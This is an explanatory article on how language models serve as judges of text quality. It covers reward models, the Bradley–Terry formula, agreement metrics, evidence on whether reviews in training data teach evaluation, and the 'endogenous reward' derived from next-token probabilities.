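# How language models judge the quality of text, where that ability comes from, and why it matters for models more capable than people

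## What does it mean for a language model to judge a text?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. People mostly use these models to write. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also used them to assess writing, for example by grading an exam answer, picking the better of two summaries or listing the faults in a piece of code. A model used this way is called a judge, and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

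Before language models judged text, evaluators used human experts or automatic measures, as Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Human experts read with care, but they are expensive and not always consistent. Automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap, but they count the words a text shares with a reference text, which works badly for something like a story. Besides replacing these measures, language models now rank finished models, give feedback to models in training and label data. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, think these uses spread before researchers had properly tested whether the models' verdicts are sound.

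Language models often judge texts on a user's instruction without having been trained to judge. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, suggested in passing that the ability comes from reviews and comments in models' training text. Where the ability comes from, how much of it a given prompt brings out, and whether the verdicts are right are separate questions. A model could have learned from excellent reviews and still judge badly because the user asked in the wrong way.

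### Base models, post-training and elicitation

Two stages of training affect how a language model judges text. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This produces a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions look like that. After the second stage, some further training on instructions and answers, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

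That further training is part of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after the base stage. Developers may fine-tune the model on example answers or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, and so makes them more likely.

The Paris example also shows elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) separate elicitation from creation by what a model can practically produce in a realistic number of attempts. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour already within that reach more frequent, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach. The two are easy to confuse when the behaviour was possible but rare. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, training multiplies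 the base model's probability for each response by e^(R/β) and rescales, where R is the response's reward and β sets how strongly the model must stay near its starting point. A response that starts out 100 times rarer than another therefore becomes more likely than it once its reward is higher by about 4.6β (the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6). Test scores can then jump without the model gaining a new ability. Li and Liu offer the boundary as an aid to diagnosis and do not claim a unique way to measure it.

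*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information it takes to bring out an ability in a model. The researchers used the length of the shortest program they could find that takes the model to a given level of performance, counting any prompt, training data or added weights as part of the program. Programs of 151 kilobytes, the size of one image, were enough for strong results on some tasks. Pre-training already made those results possible, though sometimes only with programs of gigabytes, and post-training cut the length by several orders of magnitude. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn nearly everything in pre-training, remains in dispute because performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training. The study tested mathematics, translation and following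 instructions, but not judging. Its results make it plausible that a base model already has most of what it needs to judge text, but do not establish it.

### The forms a verdict takes

Gu and colleagues define a judge's verdict as whatever the model generates when given the text and a context, usually an instruction and a standard. A judge in this sense is an ordinary text generator, and changing the instruction can change the verdict.

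Suppose a scientific paper reports that a new method improves translation quality by 0.4 points, and two peer reviewers respond. Review A reads: "The 0.4-point gain rests on one training run, and the older system varies by 0.6 points between runs. Please run both systems five times." Review B reads: "An interesting paper, mostly well written. The experiments could be stronger." The standard for judging the reviews is how useful each one is to the paper's authors.

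A judge can score each text separately, giving Review A 8 out of 10 and Review B 3, say. It can also compare the two and choose Review A. Some set-ups allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good texts from a tie between two bad ones. A judge can also write a critique, such as that Review B names no experiment and no remedy, while Review A questions a particular number and proposes a test that would settle the doubt. Gu and colleagues also list yes/no questions ("Does the paper support this claim?") and multiple-choice questions, which work like very coarse scores.

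Scores are convenient because they put thousands of texts on one scale, but the rater has to apply that scale consistently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two answers. Models seem to be in a similar position, since Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models agree with people more closely on comparisons than on scores. But a comparison doesn't show how good either text is, because a rater given two useless reviews still picks one as the better.

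A critique carries the most information, because a writer can act on it. Huang and colleagues favour critiques as training feedback, partly because critiques don't require a separately trained scoring model. They leave open how to ensure that a critique is faithful, and a fluent critique may describe a fault that the text does not have.

Review A could be specific but wrong. The paper's appendix might report five runs of each system, and the reviewer might have missed them. A judge that sees only the two reviews couldn't know this. If the standard were courtesy instead of usefulness, Review B might win even if Review A were correct. Evaluation ability therefore means how reliably a model tells better texts from worse ones by a stated standard, and how well a model can judge depends on what it gets to read.

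### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Comparisons are easier to collect than scores, but reinforcement learning requires a numerical score. Developers therefore usually train a reward model, which gives a text a number that represents its quality. They train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one people preferred.

The mathematics comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which people also apply to sports results. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item A beats item B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). With each strength written as e^r, where the score r can be any number, this becomes

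P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If a reward model gives Review A a score of 1.2 and Review B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers Review A is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

To build the model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Training then lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person preferred Review A and about 1.31 if they preferred Review B, and the larger loss produces a larger correction. Because a reward model starts out as a language model, much of its ability to judge may have been there before it was trained on preference pairs.

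The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 0.73, so a reward of 1.2 can't be read on its own like a mark out of ten. The formula also assumes that one number per text can explain people's choices. If half the raters care about rigour and half about tone, a single score can at best be a compromise between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes other designs for problems with checkable answers. An outcome reward model estimates the chance that a solution is correct, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

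### How researchers test a judge

The simplest test is accuracy on preference pairs, meaning how often the judge picks the same winner as the people who labelled them. Guessing gives 50%. The significance of a score of 80% depends heavily on the pairs, because it is easy to choose an excellent essay over a page of nonsense. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) points to JudgeBench, a set of deliberately hard pairs from 2024 on which many judges that were strong at the time did only slightly better than chance.

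When a judge gives scores, researchers usually report how well they correlate with human ratings. Pearson's coefficient r is 1 when the judge's scores rise and fall in exact proportion to the human ones, while Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients compare only the order. A constant error doesn't change any of these coefficients. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that always scores 0.3 points lower than people. Its correlation with human ratings is an excellent 0.95, but its actual agreement with them is only moderate.

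Actual agreement needs a correction for luck. If people call 90% of a set of texts acceptable, a judge that says "acceptable" every time agrees with them 90% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement to expect by chance. The lazy judge has P_o = P_e = 0.9 and a kappa of zero. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge decided whether models' responses broke a given rule. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, which came to a kappa of 0.71. The people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time, a kappa of 0.76, so the judge was nearly as consistent with them as they were among themselves.

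Whether a model passes as a judge depends partly on how its agreement with people is measured. Han and colleagues had 54 models mark 1,994 answers that three expert annotators had also marked. Thirty-six models reached the study's correlation threshold of 0.80, but only 27 of these also passed a test based on kappa. The annotators agreed with one another at an average kappa of about 0.80, and a model failed if its agreement with them was one standard deviation or more below that average. The standard deviation here measures how much agreement varies between pairs of annotators. Four of the 27 models were more than one standard deviation above the human average. Han and colleagues say this may mean that the four are more reliable, or that they oversimplify cases that are hard to judge.

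All these measures take the human label as the right answer. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for errors in the labels, so a judge that repeats people's mistakes scores very well. This is the main objection Chehbouni and colleagues raise. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Correlation with human ratings shows that a judge is valid only if the ratings themselves are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues examine SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries. Its annotators compared five summaries at once on a scale from 1 to 5. Later researchers had judges rate the same summaries for fluency on scales from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, sometimes with a different definition of fluency, and still compared the judges' scores with the original ratings.

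The human labels used to check a model judge can also be unreliable. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models give way under argument, two people labelling the same 30 items reached a kappa of only 0.395. The judge's agreement with people on those items was about the same, at 0.405 to 0.469. Thirty items is a small sample, but no judge can agree closely with people who do not agree with each other. Agreement is higher on clearer tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, ten studies report a kappa, with values from 0.59 to 0.88.

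One remedy is to have people re-examine the disputed items. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for the items in a 990-item sample on which at least one of two judges, one of them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had contradicted the published label. The reviewers did not see that label, so that the researchers could separate the judges' errors from errors in the data. A language model also rated the items, but a person made every final decision, because a model may fail on the same items as the judges under test. This works as long as people can tell which answer is right, so it fails for a superhuman model, meaning one whose outputs even experts cannot reliably assess.

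### What Huang and colleagues conjectured

The suggestion that models may get their ability to judge from reviews and comments appears in two sentences of a December 2024 position paper by Huang and colleagues. They are writing about "superalignment", the problem of keeping a model in line with human values when it is stronger than the experts who would supervise it. In a short survey of evaluation methods, they discuss judges that work from a prompt alone. They write that models may have picked up the ability to evaluate without supervision from pre-training text that resembles evaluation, and they give comments and reviews as examples. They add that, for assessing the alignment of superhuman models automatically, it is important "to trace the root of the evaluation ability of AI models" and so to stimulate that ability fully.

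They word this as a conjecture, and they report no experiment and cite no study to support it. Shortly before, they write that it is "still unclear" how GPT-4 acquired its general ability to criticise. Gu and colleagues instead credit reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they say made the move from writing to evaluating possible by bringing models closer to human values and reasoning. GPT-4 had been through both pre-training and this kind of post-training, so we can't tell from its skill as a judge which was responsible.

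The two sentences contain three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. The claim about origin is that models learn to judge from text that resembles evaluation, such as reviews and comments. If so, removing such text from a model's training data should harm its judgment more than removing the same amount of any other text.

The claim about elicitation is that knowing where the ability comes from helps to elicit it in full. This could be false even if Huang and colleagues are right about the source, because ordinary prompts or a modest amount of training might elicit the full ability wherever it comes from.

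The most ambitious claim is that automatic assessment of superhuman models requires tracing where the ability to judge comes from. People can check a thermometer against melting ice without knowing how it was made, and they might likewise come to trust a judge by testing only its verdicts. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on whether such tests exist for work that no person can mark.

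## Do reviews and comments in the training data teach a model to judge?

Reviews and comments could teach a model to judge because they often appear in training text after the work they assess. For example, a forum answer might be followed by the reply "This fails when the list is empty." A model can predict that reply better if it can detect the fault in the answer. Learning to predict millions of such replies might therefore also make a model a good critic.

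*OPT* (2022) describes a family of language models trained partly on Reddit discussions. The developers kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which cut the Reddit text by about 66%. Such a chain shows how people respond to a comment but mostly leaves out the competing replies to it, so a model trained on it gets little practice at comparing them.

### A network that learned sentiment from product reviews

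Early evidence that predicting reviews can teach a model something about opinions came from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character). The network had 4,096 units, each holding a number that changes as the network reads.

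The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to predict from the units whether a review was positive or negative. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on just one unit classified 92.30% correctly, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. That unit also affected the text the network generated. When the researchers fixed it at its positive value, the network produced praise, and when they fixed it at its negative value, the network produced mostly complaints.

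Radford and colleagues say it is an open question why the network represented sentiment so neatly. They suggest that sentiment helps with prediction because it is an important part of a review. If the first half of a review is angry, the second half probably is too. Huang and colleagues' conjecture relies on a similar mechanism, in which a model learns something about opinions because doing so helps it predict text. Radford and colleagues still needed labelled examples to find the unit and set the threshold.

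The network did less well on text other than product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With all 598,000 reviews it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on common word sequences. Radford and colleagues point out that Yelp reviewers care about hospitality and location, which don't come up in product reviews. The network did worse still at rating how close two image descriptions are in meaning. Its ratings correlated with human ones at 0.79, against 0.86 for an older method that had learned from books. What a model learns to represent therefore depends on what it reads, as the conjecture requires.

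But the sentiment unit detects a judgment that the reviewer has already made about a film. To judge the film's script, a model would have to read the script and form its own view. Sentiment also doesn't show how good a review is. Of the two peer reviews in the previous section, the friendly but empty Review B is more positive than Review A but less useful.

### Training on votes

Forums also contain votes, which are closer to a direct judgment of quality. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used votes in a stage they call preference model pre-training. This stage comes after ordinary pre-training and is meant to help the model learn more from the small, expensive set of human preference pairs it trains on next.

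They built millions of pairs from three websites:

- On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, each answer got a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who had asked the question accepted it. An accepted answer with 15 upvotes scores 5, and an unaccepted one with 3 upvotes scores 2. Two answers to one question with different scores made a pair, and there were 5.8 million of these.
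- On Reddit, a pair consisted of two comment threads that differed only in the last comment. The thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better. This gave 1.1 million pairs.
- On Wikipedia, the researchers looked for edits that reverted suspected vandalism. The restored text counted as better than the vandalised text, which gave 1.4 million pairs.

Training worked better when Askell and colleagues converted each ranking into a choice of labels. If answer A beat answer B, the model learned to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". Compared with training on the rankings directly, this raised accuracy by about 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and about 2 points after 5,000. Their explanation is that a model trained on one forum's ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks texts differently. They tested this with an artificial ranking of 676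 symbols. The more the first-stage ranking differed from the final one, the more slowly the model learned the final one. When the two rankings differed enough, the model would have done better without the first stage.

The researchers tested whether the stage helped models choose between summaries, choose the sensible continuation of an event and answer several kinds of moral question. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, models above about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) improved significantly, while smaller ones did not seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, large models gained less. Votes on programming answers have little to do with moral questions, so the models probably learned something fairly general from the votes.

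In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took the same idea much further. For each forum question, they randomly picked two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). They first compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent on three sets of test pairs. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety. RM-Bench includes answers with deliberately inserted errors. The last column shows agreement with users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

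| Source of the votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chatbot Arena users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

Training on the mathematics board alone worked about as well as training on the whole of Stack Exchange, even for predicting what chatbot users like. Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences carry over between subjects. But the model may already have learned most of what it needed in pre-training, in which case almost any set of careful votes would have brought it out. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, although the poor results for Reddit and Quora show that the votes do matter.

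They then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. Models of every size got steadily better at detecting flaws, such as a planted factual error or a well-written reply that misses the question. Whether they got better at judging which answer is correct depended on their size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six tests of correctness. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on others, including a set of difficult science questions. The 72-billion model improved on all six.

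More votes did not help the models match subjective preferences, whether the labels came from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. Later training mostly improved the results on pairs where the shorter answer had won, so the models relied less and less on length. Chatbot users and GPT-4 often favour longer answers, so the models moved away from their preferences. Once the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the largest model matched people's preferences better than the 7-billion-parameter model, though it was still slightly worse at matching GPT-4's. More training data still brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that forum voters and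 the other raters also disagree about things besides style. More votes from one community teach a model that community's standard more exactly, which doesn't help if the test uses a different standard.

Both studies show that forums contain a lot of usable information about quality. But they used the votes as labels, training the model directly on which of two texts was better. Huang and colleagues were writing about models trained to predict the text of reviews and comments, without such labels. A model could learn to judge well from votes even if predicting the comments had taught it nothing about judging.

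### Forum text without the votes

Askell and colleagues also compared versions of their extra stage, which comes closer to testing the conjecture. In one version, they trained the model only to predict the better text in each pair. After fine-tuning, it did about as well as a model that had skipped the stage. Training only to score the pairs helped when there were few fine-tuning examples, but with enough of them it did worse than skipping the stage. Training on both tasks together worked best.

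More forum text brought no visible gain in judging, which is weak evidence against the conjecture. The better texts came to at most 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Reddit and 5.9 billion from Stack Exchange, while the models had already trained on 400 billion tokens, some of them from Stack Exchange. If models do learn to judge from forum text, these may already have learned most of what they could from it. The researchers also hadn't selected the text for criticism, and much of it was advice or conversation.

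To train a model called *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on questions, answers, and replies that explicitly criticised the answers. The replies came from Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit communities, and paid experts wrote another 1,317 critiques. Votes only helped to decide which replies to keep. For example, if someone replied that an answer contained an error, the reply had to have more votes than the answer. The researchers also kept replies that had led someone to edit their answer.

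Human raters preferred Shepherd's critiques to those of two other models built on the same base, and on average rated them about as highly as those of the ChatGPT of the time. One of the two, Alpaca, was trained to follow instructions and tended to praise every answer. The other, SelFee, was trained on 178,000 examples generated by ChatGPT, including feedback, and its own feedback was often too vague to locate an error. Critical text written by people can therefore help turn a base model into a useful critic. The result doesn't show that the forum replies created the ability to critique, because the base model may already have had it and only needed to learn the format. There was also no comparison with a model trained on the same amount of other human writing, and the expert critiques contributed to Shepherd's performance.

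### What a judge inherits from its base model

There is better evidence for the broader claim that pre-training shapes a judge's verdicts, whichever documents are responsible, than there is for the conjecture. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

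The question had 54 versions, half about something good and half about something bad, such as "the worst thing ever". When the question was about something good, reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships. When it was about something bad, the pattern reversed. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities the base models gave to these words before any post-training. They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference was surprisingly durable.

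In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) studied whether post-training changes a model's taste as a judge. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model through post-training. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable. As measured by a model from the other family, the stories became 7.0 to 9.2% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% less for Zephyr. But when the same models chose the better of two stories, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than a percentage point. This suggests that post-training can change how a model writes without changing its taste much, though the study covers one aspect of taste in two families of small models.

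Neither study connects the models' judgments to reviews in the training data. Llama and Gemma may prefer different words because of the novels, news or code they trained on, or because of how their developers filtered the text.

### Knowledge and reasoning as the source

The main alternative to the conjecture is that a model judges well because it knows a lot and reasons well. On this account, a model that can solve an equation can also check a solution without learning from reviews. Review A in the earlier example contains the objection that a gain of 0.4 points means little when results vary by 0.6 between runs. A reader could learn to make that objection from a statistics textbook.

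The results for different sizes of WorldPM fit this account. All the models learned from the same votes, but only the largest improved on every test of correctness, so the votes can't explain the difference. The largest base model presumably knew more of the mathematics, code and science in the tests.

Models also learn to find faults before any post-training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, planted errors in chains of reasoning and tested whether models could still reach the right answer. The ability appeared early in pre-training and improved steadily. By 4 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model corrected itself on all six of the study's tasks. This timing fits the conjecture, since the model read more reviews and corrections as training went on, but it fits equally well if fault-finding grows with general competence.

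If judging depends on general competence, training a model on other tasks should make it a better judge. Two fine-tuning studies had different results. *Libra* (2025) added reasoning examples that involved no judging to the training data of a 32-billion-parameter judge, and accuracy on a test of judging reasoning rose from 76.2% to 77.1%. Adding general examples raised accuracy on RewardBench from 89.3% to 90.7%. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) found that removing general instruction data had minimal effect on judging. Both effects are small, and fine-tuning adds very little to what a model has learned in pre-training, so these results are weak evidence about where the ability first came from.

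Knowledge and reasoning seem to help much less with matters of taste. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 language models had to pick the piece of writing that people preferred. Their average accuracy was 53.9%, barely better than guessing, and the models that reasoned explicitly were not consistently better. Specialised reward models averaged 58.2%. These results are also a problem for the conjecture that reading reviews teaches models to judge. The web is full of reviews of novels and films, so if the conjecture were right, models should be good at judging creative writing. The low scores could also mean that people disagree too much about such texts for any judge to do well, or that the prompts failed to bring out the models' ability.

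On balance, the rival account explains more of the evidence from tasks with right or wrong answers. Reviews may still teach a model what people look for in a text and how they phrase criticism. Both accounts could then be partly true, but nobody has shown how much of the ability each explains.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would remove reviews and comments from the pre-training data, or add more, and measure how well the resulting model judges text. No one appears to have published such a test.

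*Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) uses a method close to it. The study uses unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses what it learned from a particular source. This takes far less computing than training a new model, but the study tests abilities such as reading comprehension, common sense and logic rather than judgment of quality. Unlearning may also damage more than it is meant to. On one reading test, the model scored 29.69 after unlearning texts on economics and 0.03 after unlearning books, which seems reasonable. But it scored only 1.59 after unlearning programs written in C, and it is hard to believe that a model learns to read English from C programs.

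Training new models avoids this problem. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of three trillion tokens, did this on a small scale by comparing models of 1.2 billion parameters, trained in the same way on datasets that differed in one decision about how to prepare the data. To test the conjecture, researchers could train one model without reviews and comments, and a second without an equal amount of other text, matched for subject and quality of writing. For the first model, they could delete the critical replies on forums but keep the questions and answers, so that it lost as little knowledge as possible.

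Both models should then receive the same small set of preference pairs. Otherwise the model without reviews might fail only because it had not learned that the task was to judge. Researchers should also measure how well each model answers questions itself. Suppose the second model picks the better answer in 75% of pairs and solves 60% of the problems on its own. If the model without reviews also solved 60% but picked the better answer in only 65% of pairs, this would be strong evidence for the conjecture. If it did worse at both, the deleted text had probably taught it general knowledge. If it matched the second model on both, reviews would not be necessary for judging.

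Another approach is attribution, which estimates which training documents made a particular verdict more likely. When a judge rejects a faulty proof, the most influential documents should be ones where people point out mistakes in other proofs if the conjecture is right, and textbooks and worked solutions if the rival account is right. Because these are only estimates, researchers would still have to remove the documents and retrain the model to confirm the result.

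It would be hard to remove all the criticism from the training data, because people criticise texts in essays, court opinions and discussions of code as well as in reviews. A filter that missed much of this might leave enough for a model to learn from. A useful experiment would also be expensive, because it would need several large models, each trained from scratch. A model of the size used for Dolma would probably be too small, and poor at judging correctness with or without reviews. Even with 15 million labelled pairs, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of WorldPM didn't get better at it.

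## Does learning to predict text produce a judge by itself?

A language model gives every text a probability, so it can rank two answers without being asked to judge them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that these probabilities contain a principled measure of quality. They claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward, and that it can be computed without further training. If they are right, learning to predict text produces a judge by itself, and the reviews and comments in the training data need not play any special part.

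### How a reward follows from predictions

In this argument, writing is a series of choices, which Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe in reinforcement learning terms in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The state s is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is the text with that token added. A reward function gives each choice a number, r(s, a).

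Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an expert's behaviour to the reward that would explain it. The version Li and colleagues use assumes that the expert usually picks the better option but not always. Let Q(s, a) be the value of choosing token a in state s, including everything that can follow. The expert then chooses a with probability

π(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ_b e^Q(s, b),

where the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. (The full formula divides Q by a constant α, which sets how random the expert is. Here α is 1.)

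A language model makes its predictions with the same formula. Its last layer gives each possible token a number, called a logit, and the formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training makes the tokens in the training text as probable as possible. Li and colleagues show that inverse soft Q-learning maximises the same quantity when it searches for Q, so the logits of a trained model can serve as Q. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues had already connected this method with next-token training and used it for fine-tuning.

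The reward is what remains of Q after subtracting the value of the next state:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ_b e^Q(s, b).

Since log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the reward also equals log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′). When we add up the rewards over a whole answer, each V that one token subtracts comes back with the next token, and only the first and last remain:

r(answer) = log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt) − V(end).

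Li and colleagues pad all answers to the same length and set Q to zero after the last token. This makes V(end) a constant, so they leave it out. V(prompt) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the ranking of two answers to the same prompt depends only on their log-probabilities.

### A three-word example

Suppose a prompt asks for a three-word review of the translation paper from the first section, and each word is one token. "Mostly well written" resembles the empty Review B, and "Gain within noise" gives Review A's main point. The numbers below are invented, with V(prompt) = 3 and V(end) = 0.

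| Token | Probability | Logit Q | V of next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| well | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.0 | −2.9 |
| written | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gain | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| within | 0.2 | −0.6 | 2.5 | −3.1 |
| noise | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The rewards of the first review add up to 0.7. Its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and log 0.1 + 3 is also 0.7. The second review has a probability of 0.01, and its rewards add up to −1.6. The totals differ by 2.3, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first, empty review a 91% chance of being the better one. This equals 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), because the strengths in the formula are now the probabilities of the two texts.

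The rewards of single words mean much less. Adding 2 to every logit after "Mostly" would leave the model's predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. But V would rise by 2 at that point, so the reward for "Mostly" would fall by 2 and the reward for "well" would rise by 2. Next-token training doesn't determine which pair of rewards is right.

Li and colleagues, however, tested a weighted sum instead of the plain one. They gave later tokens less weight, reasoning that early tokens influence what follows. On RM-Bench, the weight falls by 7% with each token until it reaches a floor of 3% of its initial value at about the fiftieth. In a 500-token answer, the first 49 tokens then count about as much as the other 451 together. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel. Adding 2 to all the logits after "Mostly" would lower the first review's score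 by 0.14 without changing the model's predictions. The score in the experiments therefore depends partly on numbers that the theory does not determine.

### How well the endogenous reward judges

Li and colleagues computed the reward from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows this reward's accuracy on RM-Bench, in per cent. It also shows the accuracy of the best of four trained reward models, and of the same Qwen model when prompted to say whether an answer is good, yes or no. The overall figures match the mean over easy, normal and hard pairs, not the mean of the four subjects.

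| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Yes/no question | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matches the trained model overall only because it does so much better on chat. In maths and code, it is only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues also used different weights for different tests, so a lead of 0.1 points means little. The Qwen model had already been post-trained to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show how well a base model would judge.

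The reward also depends on instructions. Li and colleagues tested it on preferences from four fields, each time with a prompt describing one field. With the prompt for academic writing, it matched 76.9% of the academic preferences. With the prompt for literature and art, it matched only 32.0% of them and ranked most of the texts the opposite way. The reward measures how well a text fits the model's predictions in a given context.

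The theory also covers the yes/no judge. If the context consists of a question, an answer and "Is the answer correct?", the log-probability of "Yes" is the endogenous reward of a one-word reply. That probability reflects how likely people are to call the answer correct, rather than how likely they are to write it. To learn this, a model needs training text in which people give sound verdicts, so reviews and comments are again a plausible source.

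### Is the training text expert writing?

Li and colleagues prove that the endogenous reward gives nearly the right preferences if the training text comes from experts who write optimally by the true standard of quality. Let ε be the largest difference between the log-probabilities that the experts and the model assign to any token in any context. For answers of H tokens, the predicted chance that one answer beats another is wrong by at most Hε/2 (with α = 1). But for answers of 500 tokens, this bound reaches 1 when ε is 0.004, and it then guarantees nothing because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

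The assumption about experts is a bigger problem. The web contains errors, advertising and careless writing, and a popular misconception may appear more often than its correction. Even accurate text can be a poor example of a good answer. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) points out that online text often gives a maths problem and its answer without the steps between them. A model that predicts such text well will assign a higher probability to the bare answer than to a full derivation, even if a student would learn more from the derivation.

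Probability can mislead even when every writer is an expert. Suppose 30% of expert reviewers object that a gain is within the noise, using 100 equally common wordings, and 1% write "Nice paper." Each wording of the objection has a probability of 0.3%, so "Nice paper" is more probable than any of them, even though 30 times as many experts made the objection.

Fine-tuning on good answers would bring the training text closer to what the proof requires. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that pre-training and this kind of fine-tuning both teach a model to imitate a dataset. But someone has to choose the good answers, so part of the model's judgment comes from that choice.

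### Triviality bias

A reward based on probability can still be useful in training. Li and colleagues used one to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, and the model's average score on five maths tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They show that a second round would add nothing, because the trained model is already optimal for the reward.

The reinforcement learning formula from the first section multiplies an answer's starting probability by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward. If R is the answer's log-probability, the answers that were most probable at the start gain the most. "Mostly well written" was 10 times as probable as "Gain within noise" at the start, and with β = 0.5 it becomes 1,000 times as probable. Rewarding probable answers can help in maths if a model's most probable answer is right more often than a random one, but in other kinds of writing it favours clichés.

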